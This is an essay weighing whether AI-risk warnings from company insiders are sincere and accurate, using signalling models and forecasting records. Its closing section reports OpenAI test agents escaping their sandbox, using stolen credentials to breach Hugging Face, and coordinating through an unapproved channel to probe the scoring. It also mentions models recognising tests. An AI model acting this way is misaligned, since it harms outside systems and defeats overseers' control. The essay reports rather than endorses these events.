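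Comparing countries gives a less clear result. According to Kundnani (2011), Washington had decided to go to war, and Berlin to oppose it, whether or not Iraq had the weapons. If national interest decided how closely people examined Curveball, the Germans should have been more sceptical than the Americans. The Local reports that former BND officials say they repeatedly warned the CIA, and that the BND's president, August Hanning, put his concerns in a letter to Tenet. But the BND also let Washington use the reports publicly, as long as it protected the source.

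The German officials had their own reason to emphasize their warnings afterwards. Five of them told Drogin and Goetz, writing in the Los Angeles Times in 2005, that Curveball had never claimed to produce germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. That is hard to reconcile with his later admission that he had told the Germans about the fatal accident.

Bush appointed the commission, and it examined only the intelligence agencies. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) complained that nobody could tell whether the agencies needed more pushing or had already had too much without looking at pressure from the White House. The commission's findings about the wall and the missing checks rest on records and interviews, so they don't depend on why Bush appointed it. We can infer little about the White House from the commission's silence on it.

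If Bush's government had already decided to invade, it had little reason to examine Curveball's motives, because no answer would have changed its plans. One CIA supervisor wrote in an email, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2007), that the war would happen "regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". Drumheller told CBS News that without Curveball the administration would probably have found something else. Powell did want to know which claims were weak, and he and his staff spent days removing doubtful ones from his speech. But he had to rely on the CIA to identify them, and its weapons analysts had already based their estimate on Curveball.

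## Forfeited equity and careers as evidence of sincerity

Curveball stood to gain a home in Germany from his story. Some AI insiders have instead lost or risked losing money by speaking out, and their supporters treat this as proof that they mean what they say. Economists have modeled when that inference is valid.

### Spence's signalling model

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence asked how a degree could raise someone's pay even if studying taught them nothing useful for the job. In his example, a capable worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less capable one is worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less capable worker 1 but the capable worker only 0.5, because studying comes more easily to her.

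Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less capable worker would have to spend 1.5 on education to earn an extra 1, so he doesn't study. The capable worker spends only 0.75 to earn the same extra 1, so she does. Employers can infer from her degree that she is capable, although studying hasn't made her any more so. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would lead only the capable worker to study. Below 1 unit both workers would study, and above 2 neither would.

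An act distinguishes two kinds of people only if one kind would find it worth the sacrifice and the other would not. Economists call such an act a costly signal, in contrast to cheap talk, which anyone can engage in without giving anything up.

A warning about AI can work in the same way. Imagine two employees, a promoter and a worrier, who each own $1 million of their company's shares. The promoter wants the share price to rise and doesn't fear the product. If people believed a warning, the product would look powerful and the share price would rise by 20 per cent. The worrier fears the product, and convincing people of the danger is worth $600,000 to her, on top of any change in the value of her shares. The public believes only speakers who have first given up a certain amount of their shares. The table shows what each employee would gain or lose by giving up that amount and issuing the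 warning.

| Shares the speaker must give up | Promoter | Worrier | Who warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$200,000 | +$800,000 | Both |
| $100,000 | +$80,000 | +$680,000 | Both |
| $500,000 | −$400,000 | +$200,000 | Only the worrier |
| $1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$400,000 | Neither |

At a price of $500,000, the promoter would lose half his shares for a $100,000 rise in the value of the rest. Only the worrier would pay that, so the public can infer that she means what she says. The same is true of any price between about $167,000 and $667,000. Below that range the promoter would pay too, so the public couldn't tell them apart, and above it neither would speak. Real listeners don't know these amounts and have to guess whether a particular loss was big enough.

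### Actions that only a believer would take

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a related idea in 2009 to explain how people decide whose beliefs to adopt. Anyone can claim that a mushroom is safe, but someone who thought it was poisonous would be unlikely to eat it. Henrich calls acts like eating the mushroom "credibility-enhancing displays". He argues that people evolved to look for them because language had made it easy to deceive others.

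Such a display doesn't have to involve a sacrifice. A sincere person loses nothing by eating a safe mushroom, while a liar would risk being poisoned. Nate Soares gave a similar display when he told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. If he believes that, he loses little by not saving. Someone who privately expected to live to 90 would be giving up a lot of financial security to keep up the pretense.

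Henrich used the idea mainly to explain how religions spread, and martyrs are among his examples. People have died for faiths that contradict one another, so a martyr's death is good evidence of what the martyr believed but not of whether it was true.

Giving up money is easier for someone who thinks the world is about to end, but how much easier depends on how likely they think that is. Evan Hubinger puts the chance at a little over 10 per cent within a decade, so $1 million of shares that he couldn't sell for ten years would still be worth almost $900,000 to him, other things being equal. Even at the 70 per cent that Marcus Williams gave, without a time limit, they would be worth about $300,000. In any case, the sacrifice can still be evidence of sincerity, because Spence's model requires it to be easier for a believer than for anyone else.

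A bigger problem arises if the speaker doubts the shares' value for some other reason. Fortune (2026) describes how Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July after eight months and advised his former colleagues to take the money while they could. He worried that competition from cheap models would force the leading companies to keep spending more, and that their revenue would never catch up. An employee who shared that view could give up shares expecting to lose little, without fearing AI at all.

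### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit terms

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024. He told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. When he left, he refused to sign the agreement that the company gave departing staff.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. In a post that Willison reproduces, she wrote that former employees could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms after signing could lose all their vested equity. According to a copy of one agreement, unvested equity would expire, and the employee would keep other equity only if the agreement listed it and remained in effect.

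Kokotajlo wrote that the equity he gave up was hard to value but was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The *New York Times* later valued the equity at about $1.7 million. If both figures are right, the family would have had no more than about $300,000 left.

Kokotajlo had already earned his OpenAI equity, and leaving the company didn't put it at risk. An employee who only wanted another job could have signed the non-disparagement agreement and kept everything. Kokotajlo risked the money only to stay free to criticise the company, so his refusal to sign is an unusually clear example of a costly signal. Someone trying to profit from OpenAI's share price would have had no reason to refuse.

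The day after Piper's report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the threat should never have been in its documents. Within a week the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Gizmodo reports that some employees had been given only a week to choose between their equity and their right to speak. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had reportedly signed the agreement, which is hard to reconcile with senior executives' claims that they hadn't known about the terms.

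Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined OpenAI still applied, so he could criticise the company but not reveal everything he had learned there.

Although he lost nothing in the end, his refusal is still evidence that he was sincere, because its strength as evidence depends on how much he expected to lose. If he had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that OpenAI would back down, his expected loss would have been about $1.36 million. His refusal would be much weaker evidence if he had been sure the company was bluffing. But he would have had trouble finding out whether it was, because former employees who had signed weren't allowed to discuss the agreement. He wrote afterwards that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

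### What Coxon gave up

Coxon's sacrifice is harder to value. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), Coxon says that employees must work at Anthropic for six months before any shares vest, and that he left after four. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably after their shares had vested. If Coxon's critics are right that he started in July, his first shares were about four months away instead of two, and he gave up something less certain.

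He hasn't said how many shares he would have received, and their price has moved a lot. At the highest valuation people were discussing when he resigned, each share would have been worth about $110, compared with the eventual offer price of $83. Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $91.88 eight days later.

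Unvested shares are worth less than vested ones because the employee has to keep the job until the vesting date, and the price can fall in the meantime. Even after the shares vest, the employee may have to wait to sell them. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

The cost also depends on what Coxon would have done if he hadn't resigned in September. The next table uses invented figures: $600,000 of shares vesting every six months, and an annual salary of $360,000 at Anthropic and $150,000 at a nonprofit afterwards. It values unvested shares at two-thirds of their full price.

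| | Compared with resigning two months later | Compared with staying two more years |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares lost | $400,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Anthropic salary lost | $60,000 | $720,000 |
| Pay from the nonprofit | −$25,000 | −$300,000 |
| Income from fame | $0 | −$200,000 |
| Net cost | $435,000 | $1,820,000 |

The middle column is the better measure of how urgent he thought the warning was, because he could have waited for the shares and then said the same things. This measure assumes that he would have become just as famous if he had spoken in November. The right-hand column measures how much he would lose by changing careers, which depends heavily on his fame. If talks and a book brought him $2 million over the two years instead of $200,000, nearly all of that loss would disappear.

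But Coxon couldn't have counted on such an income when he resigned, since most resignations attract little attention. He expected some publicity because he had already spoken to the *Wall Street Journal*, but according to an AFP interview in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he was "very surprised by everything" that followed. The reporter thought the attention had been hard on him, so he hasn't only benefited from it. He now plans to work for a nonprofit, which would almost certainly pay far less than an AI company.

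Coxon would have kept his OpenAI shares whether or not he left Anthropic, so they don't reduce the amount he gave up, but they made the loss easier to bear. Giving up $435,000 is a much smaller sacrifice for someone with $5 million in another company than for someone with no savings. According to Free Press Journal, Coxon said the financial cost barely affected his decision. That may be because the danger seemed too great for money to matter, or because he could afford the loss.

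### The Stanford conversation

On 9 November, at about the time his first Anthropic shares would have vested, Coxon appeared at Stanford University with the political scientist Rob Reich. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) held the event with its AI Governance Lab and lists it in *Regulation, Policy, Governance*.

NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Reich asked Coxon why he still had shares in OpenAI if he thought its technology could threaten humanity. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered. "I agree, it's blood money." Reich told him that he could take the moral high ground. Coxon agreed and said he would donate the money if he thought for a moment that it would change anything. When Reich suggested that a donation might give him more moral credibility, Coxon replied that Reich could also stop asking the question. Reich called this a dodge, and Coxon said, "Yeah."

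People mocked him for it on social media. A few days later he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, though he didn't name any. The stake could be large, since a private funding round in November reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion.

Reich had a point about consistency, but while Coxon owns the shares, he is arguing against his own financial interest. He wants governments to slow AI companies down, which would probably make OpenAI less valuable. Once he gives them away, he will have nothing to lose from the policy he supports. The shares count against his credibility only if warnings like his raise OpenAI's value, either by advertising the technology or by damaging Anthropic, its rival. The thread accused both companies, so it was a poor way to damage only Anthropic.

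His promise to donate is also weaker evidence than a donation. He made it after public ridicule had given him a reason to, and he can still change his mind. Anthropic's seven founders have made a much larger promise, to give away 80 per cent of their shares, but Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) notes that, according to the share-sale documents, it isn't legally binding. In *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, Lake (2026) estimates Clark's wealth at $23.3 billion. If nearly all of that is Anthropic stock, giving away 80 per cent would still leave him about $4.7 billion.

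Coxon may not be free to give the shares away whenever he likes. Field (2025) reports in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* that OpenAI staff had complained for years that the company wouldn't let them donate equity, and that it changed its policy only in November 2025. Even then, the change applied only to current and former employees with eligible shares. Coxon's keeping the shares until then therefore doesn't show whether he was willing to donate them.

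Coxon also admitted at Stanford, "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving." He said he might have had more influence by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back. That makes his sacrifice look smaller, because someone who can return to a highly paid job hasn't given it up for good. But he was unsure only about how best to reduce the danger, so his doubts don't mean he has changed his mind about the danger itself.

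### Which charges a sacrifice answers

In the example of the promoter and the worrier, the worrier would make a sacrifice to convince people of the danger because she is afraid. An angry employee might sacrifice just as much to embarrass the company. Spence's model can separate people who would make the sacrifice from people who wouldn't, but it can't distinguish their reasons for making it.

| Sacrifice | Profit | Ideology | Grievance | Planted agent |
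|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up unvested shares (Coxon) | Answers it for that company's shares | No answer: a believer would pay too | No answer: an angry employee might pay too | No answer: a sponsor could repay the loss |
| Risking vested shares to stay free to speak (Kokotajlo) | Strong answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Leaving a well-paid career | Partial answer, if the next job pays less | No answer | No answer | No answer |
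| Donating shares kept from another employer | Removes that interest once the money has gone | No answer, and a gift to AI safety groups fits the charge | No answer | Little or no answer |

A sacrifice can even make some of these explanations more likely. Suppose a listener hears a warning and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the speaker wants to make money, 30 per cent that ideology would have produced the warning anyway, 10 per cent that the speaker has a grievance and 30 per cent that the speaker saw something alarming. The listener then learns that the speaker gave up a fortune. If 2 per cent of profit-seekers and 40 per cent of the others would do that, the chance of a profit motive falls to about 2 per cent. The chance that the speaker saw something alarming rises to 42 per cent, but the chance of ideology also rises to 42 per cent, and the chance of a grievance rises to 14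 per cent.

Effective altruists are an obvious example of people who give up money for their beliefs. A Takvim article about Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least a tenth of their income to good causes, names Coxon among people who have made a giving pledge. A critic who already thinks he is an ideologue can cite the pledge, the lost shares and the promised donation as further proof, but none of them shows that he would have warned of danger regardless of what he saw.

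Someone who planned to donate most of their shares would lose less personally by leaving early, because charities would bear much of the loss. They might still care a great deal about that loss. Infobae reports that Anthropic adds shares of its own when employees donate theirs, and that about half the staff take part, so if a donor leaves before vesting, the charity also loses the shares Anthropic would have added.

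A sacrifice answers the charge of profit so well that people can easily think it answers the other charges too. People also commonly make the reverse mistake of doubting a warning because the person giving it made no such sacrifice. If Coxon had stayed until November and then resigned with his first shares, he would have known slightly more about Anthropic and had a slightly weaker answer to anyone who called him greedy, but an AI catastrophe would have been just as likely.

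### People the price silences

OpenAI's old exit terms show that sincere people can stay silent if speaking would cost them too much money. Jacob Hilton, who had done alignment research there, wrote in May 2024 that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement a little over a year earlier solely to avoid losing his vested equity. Until the company released him from it, outsiders could have mistaken his silence for a lack of concern.

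In June 2024, within weeks of OpenAI dropping its threat to take vested equity, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter calling for better protection for people who raise concerns. Six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Current employees still had jobs and unvested shares to lose.

The sums are now much larger at Anthropic. *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion column, cites an estimate that nearly 600 employees each made more than $100 million from the flotation. Vested shares don't tie anyone to the company unless it can take them back, and great wealth makes it easier to leave. The people under the most pressure are probably those whose main fortune hasn't vested yet. Some also have children to support, or a work visa that gives them up to 60 days to find another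 employer or leave the United States.

A high price also changes which worried employees the public hears from. A company might have 90 employees who are moderately worried and would give up $200,000 to warn people, and 10 who are terrified and would give up $2 million. If speaking costs $1 million, only the 10 will speak. All of them are sincere, but listeners who take them as typical will greatly overestimate how frightened the company's staff are. Listeners who notice how extreme the speakers are may instead wrongly conclude that only fanatics worry about AI.

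If the company stops making employees give up equity to speak, the other 90 can speak too, and the public gets a better idea of what employees think. But each warning becomes weaker evidence of sincerity, because someone who only wants attention can also give one without losing equity. The public is still better off if it can check what employees say in other ways, such as asking for documents or questioning their colleagues.

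### Staying for reasons of conscience

Hubinger would stay at Anthropic if he sincerely thought he could make the technology less dangerous, but an unworried researcher would also stay, for the pay. So his decision to stay is almost no evidence of whether he means what he says.

The best argument for Coxon staying is that Anthropic would go on building AI without him, and his replacement might be less careful. He found this persuasive enough to doubt his resignation. But the argument is also convenient for anyone with unvested shares, and it would justify staying however badly the company behaved.

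Coxon also gave a reason on the other side, telling the Stanford audience that AI companies only "give lip service to slowing down" because they fear a mass exodus of staff. If that is true, employees can influence a company only as long as its managers think they might leave. Someone who would stay whatever happened has no such influence, though they may still do useful research. Neither Coxon nor his former colleagues can easily show whether leaving or staying does more good, so two people with the same fears could reasonably choose differently.

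Employees who stay can make sacrifices too. Takvim names Hubinger among those who have made a giving pledge. A pledge of 10 per cent would leave him with most of his financial interest in Anthropic, so it is a better sign of generosity than of independence. The founders' promise covers a much larger share of their wealth, $112 billion at the offer price according to KSL, but they would still hold about $28 billion of stock between them.

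An employee could offer better evidence by saying in advance what would make them resign. Coxon told AFP that Anthropic should refuse to let its models build their own successors without human help, and accused it of planning to start as early as next year. A researcher who shares that concern could publicly promise to leave if Anthropic does so, before knowing how much their shares will be worth by then. If Anthropic went ahead and the researcher stayed without explaining why, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that the researcher stayed mainly out of conscience.

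## Whether sincere warnings are more accurate

A listener convinced that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say still has to decide whether they are right. Sincerity makes a warning better evidence, but how much better depends on how well the speaker can tell a real danger from an imaginary one.

### A formula for a warning's weight

Let s be the probability that a speaker is sincere. A sincere speaker warns about a real danger with probability r and about an imaginary one with probability f, the false-alarm rate. An insincere speaker, such as someone who only wants attention, always warns. If the danger is real, the warning can come from a sincere speaker who noticed it (probability s × r) or from an insincere one (probability 1 − s). Putting f in place of r gives the probability of a warning when there is no danger. Dividing the first total by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

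(sr + 1 − s) / (sf + 1 − s)

The table shows this ratio for speakers who would warn about 80 per cent of real dangers if they were sincere, so r is 0.8. The numbers are invented.

| False-alarm rate (f) | 50% chance of sincerity | 90% chance of sincerity | Certainly sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a listener starts with a 10 per cent estimate of the danger and thinks the speaker is as likely to be sincere as not. If the speaker rarely raises false alarms (f = 0.1), becoming certain of their sincerity raises the listener's estimate after a warning from 15 per cent to 47. If the speaker often raises them (f = 0.4), the estimate rises only from about 13 per cent to 18. A speaker who warns just as often when there is no danger (f = 0.8) tells the listener nothing, however honest they are, because sincerity doesn't make them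 any better at recognising danger.

Small doubts about a speaker's sincerity weaken a warning most when the speaker is a good judge of danger. Such a speaker gives so few false alarms that a 10 per cent chance of insincerity would account for more than half of the false warnings a listener could expect, and would cut the ratio from 8 to 4.3.

The formula assumes that insincere people always warn. If they would keep quiet, perhaps to protect their shares, both 1 − s terms disappear and the ratio is r/f whatever s is. So a listener needs to worry about insincerity only if an insincere person would have a reason to warn.

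The same person's r and f can also differ greatly from one claim to another. An engineer may be an excellent judge of whether a model passed a test but a poor judge of what governments will do about the result.

### Sincere people who were probably mistaken

In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began testing LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, for hate speech. He came to believe it was sentient. He told his managers, found a lawyer to represent the model and took his story to the *Washington Post* in June 2022. Google suspended him for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him the following month. The company said its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his evidence and found it didn't support his claim. Most outside experts who commented agreed with Google.

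Lemoine had access that outsiders lacked, and he lost his job over his claim that LaMDA was sentient, which he seems to have believed. But his main evidence was transcripts in which LaMDA produced sentences about its emotions and its fear of being switched off. A model trained on huge amounts of human conversation will tend to produce such sentences when someone asks about its feelings, whether or not it has any, so the transcripts were very weak evidence and collecting more of them wouldn't have helped. Nobody can disprove his claim, because there is no agreed test for sentience, but he had no good evidence for it.

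When the *Post*'s reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine told her that it had assumed she wanted a robot because she had never treated it like a person. His explanation meant that either answer would have fitted his belief, just as Nosenko's accusers could explain his account whether he agreed or disagreed with Golitsyn.

Experts can be sincerely wrong too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them. Hinton was a leading expert on neural networks, but he was also predicting what would happen to a medical profession, which he knew less about. His later warnings about losing control of AI also combine expert knowledge with guesses about the wider world.

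In *The Antichrist*, written in 1888, Friedrich Nietzsche denied that martyrs prove anything about the truth of their cause, and doubted that any martyr had ever had anything to do with truth. The formula supports only the first claim. A willingness to suffer can convince listeners that s is close to 1, but the strength of the evidence then depends on r/f, which may be high. A martyr who goes to prison for reporting that she saw a factory pour poison into a river gives strong evidence, because she was in a good position to see it.

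### Newport's reply to the Anthropic staff

The computer scientist Cal Newport posted *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* the day after several Anthropic employees made their fears public. He accepts that they believe what they say but argues that they are wrong about the technology. He writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. In his view, the companies avoid this problem by claiming that their models will work out how to build better ones, an idea he says Silicon Valley futurists have promoted since the 1960s.

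Newport's opinion of the companies' motives seems to have changed more than his opinion of their technology. Observational Epidemiology's *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), a blog post, credits him with the joke that Anthropic had earned the Nobel Prize for marketing. By September, conversations with people connected to the companies had persuaded him that belief in a superintelligent future really drives much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour. His technical objection applies whether the companies are marketing or sincere, so he could change his mind about their motives without revising it.

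In the *New York Times* in June, Newport had criticised *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's report on AI that designs its own successors. Anthropic conceded that "we are not there yet" and that such systems are not inevitable, but thought they could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Its evidence included its own data. For example, it reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Outsiders can't easily check that number. Even if it is right, writing the code that engineers ask for falls short of deciding what a better model should look like.

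Recent test results make Newport's confidence harder to share. A reader of his post pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without special training. In March 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported a best score of about 0.5 per cent for leading models. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard version, and 99.9 per cent with extra software features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory. The reader described the test as completely solved, which is true only of the higher score. Another reader replied that such benchmarks don't measure raw intelligence. They certainly don't measure the ability to take over the world, but someone who thinks AI is many breakthroughs away from superintelligence should have been surprised by how quickly these scores rose.

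Newport also doesn't explain why "we have no idea how" would mean "it won't happen soon". Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade doesn't require anyone to know today how to build a superintelligence. He might, for example, put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 25 per cent and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 45 per cent, which gives about 11 per cent overall. If Newport put the first figure at 2 per cent and accepted the second, his answer would be about 1 per cent. They would then disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and evidence can bear on that before anyone builds a superintelligence.

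Newport doesn't find their sincerity reassuring. He argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way, and he supports outside intervention partly because he considers them "far too weird" to act reasonably. The second point is a criticism of the people themselves, but his argument about how the race affects their judgement would also worry someone who shares their fears. Coxon has made a similar point about the pressure to cut corners.

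### What insiders know that others don't

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the large AI companies work with new models for weeks before release and have early training data on future models months in advance. An insider may therefore be warning about progress that outsiders can't see yet.

Coxon had this kind of advantage at OpenAI. Hindustan Times reports that in late 2023 he got early access to Q*, the company's first reasoning model, which broke large problems into pieces and worked through them. He gave it a tricky crossword and marvelled at how it reasoned. OpenAI released a reasoning model to the public in September 2024, so he had known for most of a year about a development that outsiders could only guess at. That helps in predicting the next year of progress, but much less in predicting the next decade. The advantage also ends once the public can try the models.

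The warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that insiders may also have a better idea of how little anyone understands these systems. According to Infostart's Hungarian news report *Az emberiség jövőjét teszik kockára az AI vezető fejlesztői* (2026), he wrote that developers grow their models more than they design them, and that training sometimes produces results that surprise even the people running it. He added that the further a model's abilities exceed ours, the harder it is to judge what it can do. This is a good reason to be uncertain about future models, which is different from expecting a disaster. Pachocki himself thought advanced AI might be needed to defend infrastructure against other AI systems.

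Working close to the technology may distort people's judgement as well as inform it. Axios describes a typical Anthropic employee who watches AI improve all day, then spends evenings and weekends discussing with similar people whether it will cure cancer or destroy humanity. Suppose living this way raises someone's chance of noticing a real danger from 50 to 90 per cent, but also raises their false-alarm rate from 10 to 30 per cent. The ratio of the first rate to the second, r/f, falls from 5 to 3, so their warnings become weaker evidence even though they miss fewer dangers.

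### The complaint that Coxon was too junior

Coxon was not senior at OpenAI, which he joined through a six-month residency for researchers new to AI. Axios calls him "low-level", and the Daily Wire, an American conservative site, calls him an "entry-level employee" with no highly specialised knowledge or impressive technical background. But the same Daily Wire article says he had spent about three years at OpenAI, and he specialised in pretraining, which few people in the world have done at OpenAI's scale. He also has a mathematics degree from Cambridge and won a silver and a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

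His work makes him a better judge of some claims than others. Will DePue, his former OpenAI colleague, told Hindustan Times that "Jacob is building the brain" and that someone else then teaches it how to behave. A pretraining researcher should know a good deal about how quickly models gain abilities. He has less reason to know how well a power company protects its computers, or whether engineers can make a very capable model behave safely, which is closer to Hubinger's field.

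Samuel Marks says that concern rises with seniority at AI companies, the opposite of what we would expect if junior staff were frightened only because they saw too little. He gives no figures, and the founders of a company like Anthropic may have been worried before they had any inside access. But as Clark notes, chief scientists and co-founders also signed "Pacing the Frontier". Their support for tools to slow AI down makes Coxon's rank a poor explanation for his worry, though it doesn't show that they share his timetable.

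The Daily Wire's stronger objection is that Coxon never explains how AI could go from hacking a website to destroying humanity. It tells him to "show your work" and argues that most critical infrastructure, such as the systems that run nuclear plants, has no connection to the internet. Physical separation makes an attack harder, but it is far from universal. In December 2015, hackers working remotely cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. Power returned within hours, so the attack doesn't show how AI could destroy humanity.

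According to TVN24's Polish report *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje. "Zaistnieje ryzyko, że wszyscy możemy wyginąć*, Coxon agrees that present models couldn't do it, because they aren't intelligent enough to outwit people on that scale. His argument depends on a later system that has improved itself. People who share this fear often compare such a system to a chess program, because a player can predict that the program will win without being able to predict its moves. This explains why someone might forecast the outcome without giving an exact plan, but we trust the chess program because we have records of millions of games, and we have no record of a contest with a superintelligence. A listener who finds the missing steps implausible can therefore reasonably give the forecast less weight.

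### What Coxon disclosed

David Sacks's question about what Coxon brought forward is fair. One speaker in the translated podcast discussion in Ciel Voilé makes the point more sharply, complaining that Coxon won't tell people what he saw at Anthropic. But Coxon did report some things he had observed.

Besides describing how models behave when they recognise a test, Coxon told Mills that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps people justify pushing ahead. This suggests that some of the fear inside Anthropic is exaggerated, and someone trying only to frighten the public would have little reason to mention it. It also matters to his argument about racing, because a company that overestimates its rivals will race harder than it needs to.

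The absence of leaked documents is only weak evidence that Anthropic had nothing to hide. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a departing researcher has seen something seriously wrong, and that one in five researchers who had seen such a thing would risk publishing proof. If no proof appears, the listener's estimate should fall only to about 26 per cent.

His claims need different kinds of checking:

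| Claim | Observation or forecast | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Models recognise when someone is testing them | Observation | Test records and other developers' reports |
| Executives express more fear in private than in public | Observation | Questioning the people who took part in the conversations |
| Companies will skip safety steps under pressure | Forecast | Comparing later safety records with the companies' own rules |
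| AI will soon improve itself without human help | Forecast | How much human work future models require |
| Such a system could kill everyone | Forecast | No direct test that anyone could survive if it came true |

Hubinger's post also mixes a claim about progress with an estimate of the risk of human extinction. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes him as saying that self-improvement "is happening faster than we thought". Anthropic can compare its recent progress with what it had expected, and outside evaluators could check the comparison, but they can't check his extinction estimate in that way. Stanciuc similarly writes that his number is newsworthy because of who said it, not because it is correct.

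### Forecasting records

Some of the people giving these warnings have made predictions that can now be checked. In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of how he expected AI to develop. He wrote it before he joined OpenAI, without the company's inside information. The team behind his later work credits him with predicting models that reason step by step, American controls on exports of AI chips, and training runs that cost $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT.

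He was wrong about other things. He expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero reached the top 10 per cent of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into rival ideological territories, which has happened much less than he predicted.

People remember this forecast partly because it turned out well. If 200 people had written such scenarios and each had a 2 per cent chance of doing this well by luck, about four would seem to have unusual foresight. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025, is a fairer test because he was already well known for forecasting. In that scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and in one of the two endings AI kills almost everyone by 2030.

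When the team graded its 2025 predictions early the following year, it found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, while most of its less numerical predictions were roughly on schedule. On one coding test, the team had expected a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025, and the best models were at about 75 per cent that August. The scenario placed some events in October 2027, 30 months after publication. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted speed, they would take about 46 months and arrive in early 2029. The team graded its own work, but many of its predictions gave figures that anyone can check.

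This grade also bears on Coxon's forecast. He speaks admiringly of *AI 2027*, according to Gizmodo, and Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* reports that he thinks some of the most aggressive timelines already look plausible. If he formed his view partly from Kokotajlo's scenario, the two forecasts aren't independent and may share a bias toward predicting events too soon.

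Most other forecasters have made the opposite mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament for experts and for "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other subjects. It later checked their predictions about AI:

| What AI achieved by 2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
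| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the experts gave these achievements a probability of about 25 per cent and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. FRI said in 2026 that the typical expert in its newer surveys also seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. So people who dismissed AI researchers as too excited about their own technology have often predicted its progress less accurately than the researchers did. But all four questions concerned the same fast-moving field, so the failures were not independent.

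Warnings about harm have a more mixed record than predictions about ability. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The company was right that such systems would soon write convincing text, but the harm it feared from GPT-2 didn't appear. Its caution may still have been reasonable, since nobody knew beforehand how people would use the model.

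### The incidents of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safety limits for the test. Townhall's *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030* (2026) reports that the agents found a software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and other bugs to move through those systems, taking more than 17,000 actions.

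In August, METR, the research organisation that Joe Benton had joined, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI hadn't approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

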